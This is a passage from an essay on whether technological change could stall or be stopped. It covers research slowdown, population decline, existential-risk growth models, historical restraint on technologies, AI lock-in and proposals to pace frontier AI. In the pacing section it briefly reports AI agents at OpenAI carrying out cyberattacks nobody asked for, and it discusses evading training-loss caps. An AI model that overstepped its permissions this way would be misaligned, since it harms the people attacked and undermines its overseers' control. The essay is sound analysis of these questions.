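The figures since then are mixed. Syverson (2026) reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, half the rate of 1995 to 2004. But Kishor notes in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that forecasters have become more optimistic. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the following ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026.

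Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land and easy technological gains. He expected the slowdown to end eventually. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he now thinks AI will add only half a percentage point to yearly US growth, because government, nonprofits, universities and health care make up about half of the economy and resist change. Added to 2 percent growth, that would mean the economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35.

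In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that the world economy grew by about 6 percent in 1965 and grows by about 3 percent now, even though it has doubled three times since. Before 1965, three doublings had normally brought faster growth. He also argues that many technologies are close to physical limits. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into motion. He concludes that growth may have peaked for good, but gives this only a "non-trivial" probability.

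Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs appeared to have stopped growing after 2018, but it has grown enormously since then. Even if the economy's growth rate has peaked, a lot could still change. At a steady 3 percent, the economy would double about every 23 years.

### When the number of researchers falls

A growing number of researchers has so far made up for falling research productivity, but that number can't grow indefinitely in a fixed population. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites Charles Jones's calculation that temporary factors account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s. One is the rising share of workers who do research, which can't exceed 100 percent. In Jones's framework, permanent growth eventually requires a growing population.

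Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the population shrinks instead. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year forever. If this year's research effort counts as 1, next year's is 0.995, the following year's is about 0.99, and so on. These numbers add up to 1/0.005, or 200, so all future research amounts to 200 years of research at today's level. Half of it takes place within the first 139 years. Knowledge and living standards level off, while the population dwindles toward zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

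If a generation lasts 30 years, a population decline of 0.5 percent a year corresponds to about 1.8 children per woman, compared with the 2.1 needed to keep the population constant. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world average at a little over 2.2, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The United States was at about 1.6 and China at about 1.0. In the UN's central projection, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If the whole world then had the US birth rate, the population would fall by about 0.9 percent a year, and Jones's sum would shrink from 200 years to about 110.

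The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that a long population decline is the most likely future. The spike is the steep rise and equally steep fall of the human population over thousands of years. They see no reason to expect birth rates to settle at the level that keeps population constant, since couples don't choose their family size with that in mind. They also warn that a smaller population would produce fewer new ideas for everyone to share.

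"Forever" is the doubtful part of Jones's assumption. He notes that ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. A group of a million people that doubled every 25 years would number a billion after 250 years, so the overall population decline could eventually reverse. Bostrom made the same argument about the Hutterites. For this to happen, the group's descendants would have to keep having large families. Even then, more people would mean more discoveries only if enough of them became researchers. Jones also sees untapped talent in the present population, especially in China and India and among women who faced barriers to becoming inventors. Using that talent could raise research effort for decades, but it is also a temporary source of growth.

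### Slower change, a plateau or a standstill

Fewer researchers and harder ideas have different long-run effects. The table shows income per person as a multiple of today's, assuming that it rises in proportion to technology and is now growing by 1 percent a year. "Harder ideas" means that each doubling of technology cuts research productivity to one-eighth of its previous level, in line with one of the estimates Jones takes from his work with Bloom.

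| Researchers and ideas | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number, ideas no harder | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 | no limit |
| Constant number, harder ideas | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | no limit |
| Falling 0.5% a year, ideas no harder | 2.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Falling 0.5% a year, harder ideas | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If ideas get harder to find but the number of researchers stays constant, income keeps rising ever more slowly. The first doubling takes about 230 years and the next almost 1,900. If the number of researchers falls, income levels off because knowledge can never pass a fixed level. The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first century. Incomes in 2126 would be about one and a half times today's in both, so income alone wouldn't show whether progress was slowing or approaching an end.

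Neither is necessarily a standstill, because a standstill also requires the basic conditions of life to stay the same. In the last row of the table, technology settles at less than twice its present level, but if the population began to shrink today, there would be fewer than 700 million people after 500 years and about 55 million after 1,000. Most of today's cities would be empty or very small. A standstill would therefore need both a stable population and almost no technological progress, but with a stable population, research would continue to produce at least slow change.

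### Would a stagnant world be safe?

A world that stopped advancing might not be able to stay where it was. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff. Resting halfway up is more dangerous than climbing on to safer ground, because the climber will eventually tire and fall. Progress might stall at a point where people can easily make engineered pathogens but can't yet defend well against them. The longer technology stayed at that level, the more likely a catastrophe would become.

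Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose simplest model makes a catastrophe certain if technology stops, also have a fuller model in which society can pay for safety. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is

δ = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *c* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential output that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make three assumptions about the exponents:

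- α is greater than zero, so new technology raises the risk if policy stays the same.
- β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further gains on safety would reduce the risk.
- β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

A single planner chooses *x* to make people as well off as possible over time. A poor society consumes everything it can, and its risk rises as its technology advances. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner eventually gives up some consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for inequality and pollution. The risk falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if doubling a person's consumption makes a further dollar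 worth less than half as much to them.

Their main result is that faster growth reduces the total risk of catastrophe over all time, because civilization spends fewer years at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to want safety. In their example, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the risk is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks in about 25 years. Civilization then has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 2025 version's more cautious conclusion is that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

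Over shorter periods, however, stagnation is safer in the same example. If technology stopped today and the risk stayed where it is, civilization would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. With continued growth, it would have about an 87 percent chance, because the risk would rise at first. Growth would become safer overall only after roughly 250 to 300 years, so the model gives little reason to think a stagnant world would be less likely to last until 2300.

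However, even endless progress can be too slow for permanent survival. With the numbers in this example, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time. With a constant number of researchers and ideas as hard to find as in the table above, it would grow only as the cube root of time. The risk would keep falling, but so slowly that its sum over all time would still be infinite.

These results depend heavily on the planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one critic argues that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't disappear as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. The objection is serious because governments deciding separately have less reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits others.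 Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing such risks, though they think the total is much larger when it includes regulation and spending with other aims.

Whether stagnation is safer also depends on where the risk comes from. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, remain dangerous long after their invention, so a stagnant world would go on facing that risk every year. Other risks come from discovering technologies whose effects nobody knows, as in a first experiment with an unfamiliar technology, and a world that stopped making discoveries would avoid those risks from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation could be safer when the risk comes from discovery.

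### Can machines replace the missing researchers?

Jones's limit of 200 years of research applies only if people do the research. If machines supplied a constant effort equal to one-tenth of today's, they would add another 200 years' worth every 2,000 years, and knowledge would have no ceiling. Progress would resemble the slower change in the table, even with no human researchers left. It could be much faster if the machine workforce grew, and it would accelerate if the research feedback loop were strong enough.

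Machines are already doing some of this work. During 2026, AI helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that an OpenAI model helped derive a new result in theoretical physics. The timing also favors this reply to Jones, because if world population peaks in the 2080s, developers have about sixty years to build machine researchers before the global decline begins, although population is already falling in some countries that do a lot of research.

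Success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where checking an answer is slow. Crop researchers have to wait for a harvest. A cancer researcher who wants to know whether a treatment improves five-year survival may have to wait five years, however quickly a machine designed the treatment. More researchers can run more trials at once, but they can't shorten a five-year trial unless they find an earlier sign of success that doctors can trust. Still, waiting limits the speed of progress but doesn't end it. There is time before 2300 for more than 50 consecutive five-year trials, each building on the last.

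A shortage of researchers may also not be what limits economic growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws this lesson from the patent study by Fort and colleagues. If firms have plenty of ideas but get less growth from them, machine researchers would add more of what firms already have. So far, AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole. Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by Nicholas Bloom summarize a survey of 6,000 executives, which found little impact on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

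Machine researchers therefore make a permanent plateau in knowledge much less likely, but ordinary life could still change slowly for some time. If Cowen is right about hospitals, universities and governments, people could know far more in 2100 than they do today and still take decades to put much of it to use.

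## Could people decide to stop change, and make the decision last?

If progress doesn't run down by itself, people could still stop it on purpose. Relinquishment is a deliberate decision to give up developing some technology, or technology in general. Bostrom considers it as an explanation for a plateau, after natural law and technical difficulty, and adds that institutions or attitudes could have the same effect without anyone intending it. He sees four difficulties:

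- Enough unwillingness has to arise to overcome what now looks like an inexorable process of research and invention.
- The decision has to bind everyone, leaving no country and no underground movement able to continue.
- It has to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever achieves all this must not itself bring about a posthuman condition.

Binding everyone to an agreement is hard even when almost everyone is willing. If each of 190 countries had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all would keep it would be about 15 percent. Making the agreement last is harder still, because the yearly chance of its collapse would have to keep falling.

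Bostrom's examples of self-defeating means are mind-control technology that changes what people want and a global surveillance system that steers human development along a fixed path. This is the weakest of his four points, because he defines a posthuman condition as requiring something like a life expectancy above 500 years or a population above a trillion, and a police state could prevent both. People there would still live human lives, but under a political order very different from today's.

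### The pressure to compete

A country may develop a technology that it would prefer nobody to have. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, can each develop a new weapon or give it up. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for that country, with 4 the best.

| | B gives it up | B develops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives it up** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A develops it** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

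If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing the weapon and 3 by holding back. If B develops it, A gets 2 by developing it too and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by developing the weapon whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless each country can check on the other and punish it for cheating.

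Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people too readily assume AI is a race of this kind. If the technology would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, they gain nothing by building it first.

The table changes if the technology has some chance of destroying both countries, whoever develops it, and destruction is worth 0. Once that chance is above 25 percent, developing the technology alone is worth less than 3, so each country prefers to hold back if the other does. But each still prefers to develop it if the other does. At a 30 percent risk, a country should hold back only if it is at least 78 percent confident that its rival will too. At a 50 percent risk, 33 percent confidence is enough. Evidence of danger can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust, provided that both governments believe it.

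### Technologies people have held back

History contains many cases of restraint, but few were both worldwide and lasting.

| Case | Who held back | How long | Main reasons it held or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | One country | About 250 years | Internal peace and isolation; ended under foreign pressure |
| Biological weapons | Most countries, with serious cheating | Since 1975 | Limited military value, revulsion |
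| Cloning people | Apparently everyone | About 30 years so far | Medical danger, little demand, revulsion |
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists in many countries | Less than a year | Researchers replaced the moratorium with safety rules |

The case of Japan comes mainly from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travelers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies used them in the civil wars of the following decades. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, then brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer guns, and in Perrin's account the samurai went back to the sword.

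Later historians doubt much of this. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used to drive animals away from their crops. Japan had mostly stopped improving guns and fighting with them, but two centuries of peace may explain this better than any decision to give them up. The shoguns had defeated their main rivals by 1615 and kept most foreigners out, so they faced no equivalent of the second country in the table. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with modern rifles.

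Biological weapons are a better test because rivals agreed to give them up. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has joined it. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make anthrax, though it used a harmless strain. Bostrom's condition that no country or underground movement can continue was therefore not met for either, even with a weapon that most armies considered unreliable.

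The effort to prevent human cloning has the best record of any attempt to stop a technology. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, though the United Nations declaration against it, adopted in 2005, isn't binding. Cloning people would be dangerous for the children, and it offers parents little that other fertility treatments don't. It also gives no country a quick military or commercial advantage, so there is almost no pressure to break the bans.

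Grace's list is much longer. It includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and the genetic modification of people. She adds that US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people worldwide a year. She takes these cases as evidence that people make real choices about technology even when it is valuable. Human genetics is her most interesting example, because many countries hold back without a treaty even though enhancement might make them more competitive. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls.

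These cases refute the claim that someone always builds whatever is possible and profitable. They are much weaker evidence that people could stop change permanently. Many of the restraints on Grace's list applied only in some countries or delayed a technology by a few decades, and none of them stopped research in general. As the Technological Completion Conjecture suggests, progress elsewhere can make an abandoned technology easier to build. An agreement not to clone people, for example, has to hold even as the cloning of animals improves every year.

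### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason why people might have to stop some technologies, even if that is hard. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one mostly by luck rather than careful policy.

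His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure of this. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, one angry person could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things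 that nearly everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Small probabilities add up quickly in a large population. If a million people could destroy civilization, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of destruction would be about 63 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the authorities would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attempts.

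Bostrom also describes dangers that don't involve lone attackers. Two states might each be able to destroy the other safely by striking first. Millions of people might each do a little harm that adds up to ruin the planet, as with a more severe form of global warming. Or researchers might set off a catastrophe in an experiment they believed was safe.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing that can stop almost any dangerous act in advance, and effective global government. He thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would sacrifice too much. He prefers to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, but this might not be enough for every black ball. To illustrate an extreme form of preventive policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software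 and human officers watch for anyone preparing a weapon of mass destruction.

The remedies, near-total surveillance or a government strong enough to overrule every state, would change the world more than it has changed since 1926. So if the hypothesis is true and technology keeps advancing, either a disaster or the measures that prevent one will end the present order.

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom doesn't claim to. Protective inventions might arrive first, and some dangers might need only narrow controls, such as those on enriched uranium. He warns that the remedies are risky too, since a government able to prevent every act of mass destruction could also prevent every revolt. But the hypothesis weakens the idea that people can keep today's freedoms and pace of invention indefinitely by leaving both alone.

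### How a state of affairs could become permanent

Past governments have failed to last for reasons that people have never been able to remove. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Officials and soldiers stop obeying. Rivals invade. The best argument that an institution could last anyway is in *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do at least what people can do across all relevant tasks. The paper argues that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that can preserve itself for a very long time.

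They argue that goals need not change when leaders die, because people can store digital information almost perfectly. Because a written constitution leaves room for dispute, an institution could also store whole minds, either AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains, and consult them whenever its rules were unclear. It could check working AI systems against stored originals and restart any that had drifted. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation every government so far has needed. Copies in many places could survive local disasters.

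Error correction can preserve an institution's goals far more reliably than handing them down as a tradition. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding goals, compares them once a year and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, the chance that at least three are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With 15 copies, the chance that at least eight are corrupted is about 1 in 1.7 trillion. An institution that kept adding copies could reduce the yearly chance fast enough to preserve its goals permanently.

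Comparing copies catches independent errors, but it would miss a flaw in the design of every copy or a mistake in the original goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that lock-in requires AI developers to solve the alignment problem, that is, to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. It also requires an institution strong enough to defeat all its rivals. They think this would be achievable if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. An alien civilization might still overthrow it, and it would eventually run out of usable energy.

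They claim that lock-in would be technically feasible. They don't say that anyone is likely to do it, or that the locked-in goals would be good. An institution might preserve a dictator's wishes, or it might preserve only a few rules, such as a ban on slavery, and leave everything else free to change.

Lock-in is the most convincing way for a civilization to remain stable, but it can't simply preserve the present. An institution would first need machines that equal or surpass people, and would then have to hand power to them. It could conceivably order them to keep human life as it was in 2026, with the same tools, jobs and lifespans. People might notice little difference, but their way of life would continue only because a far more advanced power protected it, and the human condition would already have changed in a basic way because machines had taken over the thinking.

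### Attempts to slow AI

AI is now the main test of whether people can restrain a technology that many governments and companies want. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is the recent proposal closest to relinquishment, though it covers only one technology and includes conditions for lifting the ban.

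Since then, leaders of AI companies have proposed slowing down without stopping. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had thought a 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

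His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, to the extent that these can be verified. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

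Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own speed. He agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of speed, or the checking, to the companies, though it is no evidence that the plan is wrong.

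Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two days after Basu's report, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The US and Chinese governments had already agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and have continued to discuss AI since, but the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

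In November, Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic has started with a voluntary version, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

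Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that the 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. If each generation of models takes three months, a 14-day wait makes the feedback loop about 15 percent longer, while a 90-day wait doubles its length. In Ord's argument, capability becomes infinite by a definite date only if the time per generation shrinks toward zero. Any fixed wait prevents that, though progress could still be extremely fast.

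OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed limiting the models themselves. Developers would use pretraining loss, which has fallen much faster since early 2026, as a shared measure of progress. They would agree on a limit, defined by loss and other measurements, and not go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Then they would set the next limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as saying that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

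A common limit on training requires a shared way to measure it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that language models divide text into small pieces, and that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic appear closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard.

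Cheating may be a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. By this measure, it would be infinitely bad at predicting ordinary text, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick this crude but might miss a subtler one. A limit on loss also lets companies keep discovering better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. If a company broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and later amendments could improve a first standard.

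The largest gap is that pretraining is only one source of progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, one drawback is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this gap. He studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a statistical model that predicts each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss.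 If the same is true of the leading companies' closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov's range is 35 to 75 percent, so "at most halve" is a central estimate and the true effect could be larger or smaller. He also doubts that the result applies to a world with a cap, where companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

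Even a cap that worked as well as Ivanov's estimate allows would only delay change. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion that reached infinity after 75 months, halving the speed throughout would move the end to 150 months. Supporters of pacing don't claim otherwise. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, which is country A's reasoning in the payoff table. So far, attempts to slow AI have produced real unwillingness to go at full speed and a few weeks of delay, but no limit that binds every developer.

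### Is standing still neutral?

People who doubt that a standstill is possible may still see it as the safe choice and think that any change needs a justification. Bostrom and Ord questioned this habit in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that many people oppose proposals to raise human intelligence because of status quo bias, a preference for a state of affairs simply because it exists.

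Experiments show how strongly people can prefer what they already have. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered both groups a swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. Knetsch had handed out the gifts without regard to what the students liked, so their tastes can't explain the result.

In this test, someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad is asked whether reducing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is at or near the best possible one, and they should be able to explain why. For example, few people who oppose raising average intelligence would want to lower it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution and history had arrived at exactly the ideal level.

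Sometimes there is a good explanation. A quantity may be near its best level because people have adapted to it, as with the amount of oxygen in the air. Change itself may be difficult or disruptive, or may carry risks that nobody can estimate. To account for the difficulty and disruption, Bostrom and Ord proposed a second test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels its effect. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent unless people act to prevent it. Anyone who wouldn't prevent it can't have opposed higher intelligence for its own sake.

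The test applies to fewer views about technology than it might seem to. Someone who wants fewer engineered pathogens, as well as no new ones, has no attachment to the present level, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly is asking for a change in its pace. The test does challenge people who would hate to return to the medicine of 1926 but think the medicine of 2026 should be the last, because they need to explain why the best stopping point happens to fall in their own lifetime.

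In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to what people lose by waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of something if medicine stays as it is. In his simplest comparison, people have on average about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, they might keep the death rate of a healthy young adult and live for about 1,400 years. Developing superintelligence then raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

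This compares going ahead now with never going ahead. Waiting a while can be better than both if researchers use the time to make AI safer. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent now, a year's delay that lowered it by more than about 0.6 percentage points would give the people alive today more expected years of life. Bostrom's fuller models include improving safety, a preference for earlier benefits and differences in quality of life. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

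The 97 percent figure depends on two choices. First, Bostrom gets the 1,400 years by assuming that superintelligence would nearly end aging for everyone. If it only doubled people's remaining years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 50 percent. Second, he deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would harm them very little, so anyone who gives them much weight should accept a far longer wait for a small gain in safety.

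## Are forecasts of a singularity too speculative to count?

When Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, he assumes that superintelligence can be built. Many critics of singularity forecasts object to this assumption. They think someone should give good evidence that a superintelligence is coming before anyone works out what to do about it.

### When "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as a cure for aging, and then treats it as settled by raising a question that demands attention now, such as who should have access to the cure. Nordmann writes that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

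His clearest example is life extension. If doctors could stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a form of killing. That conditional is true, but some advocates drop the condition and call anyone who doubts the research an accomplice to murder, without asking whether the research has any chance of success.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. "If the trend continues, the Netherlands will be under water" is also a conditional, but people responded by first checking whether the trend was real and then looking for ways to change it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. He thinks ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on immortality leaves less for technologies already in use.

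Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. The comparison is unfair, because a possibility can deserve consideration at much less than even odds. It is also weaker now than when he made it, because in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

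The usual reply to Nordmann is that people insure their houses without believing they will burn down. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is worth some attention. This reasoning is sound as long as the probability stays in the calculation, but Nordmann is right that people sometimes drop it. Suppose an argument has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has a probability of about 6 percent, so someone who grants each step for the sake of argument and then plans as if the conclusion were certain has overstated its probability sixteenfold.

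But companies and outside evaluators now do for AI what he praised in the case of the climate. They measure the trend, argue about whether it is accelerating, and propose ways to slow it. His criticism still applies to forecasts that depend on breakthroughs nobody has begun to make, such as uploading human minds into computers.

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) extends the criticism to people who extrapolate curves. In 2002, patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain-computer link. By 2006 they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Some enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had ignored the great concentration needed to send each bit.

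In 2023, two American teams reported brain implants that let people who had lost intelligible speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts had been too optimistic in extrapolating from earlier progress. Speed had risen 20-fold in the four years to 2006, a rate that would have brought a gain of more than 300,000-fold over the next 17 years, but the actual gain was less than 100-fold. Listing the obstacles of the time was also a poor guide, because engineers got around the one Nordmann considered critical by reading the brain's signals for attempted speech.

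Nordmann also doubts that change is accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, mainly saw the spread of computers and the birth-control pill. He understates what medicine did in his own time. He writes that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", but the US stroke death rate, adjusted for age, fell by about three-quarters between 1960 and 2008. Still, his comparison fits Smil's and Gordon's view that the late nineteenth century was the most inventive period. It is good evidence against Kurzweil's law but has little bearing on Good's argument, which doesn't require any earlier acceleration.

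### Would machine intelligence keep growing?

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed philosophical criticism. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude beyond people. In one model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He thinks the hypothesis is improbable, though he doesn't call it impossible, and that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for such growth.

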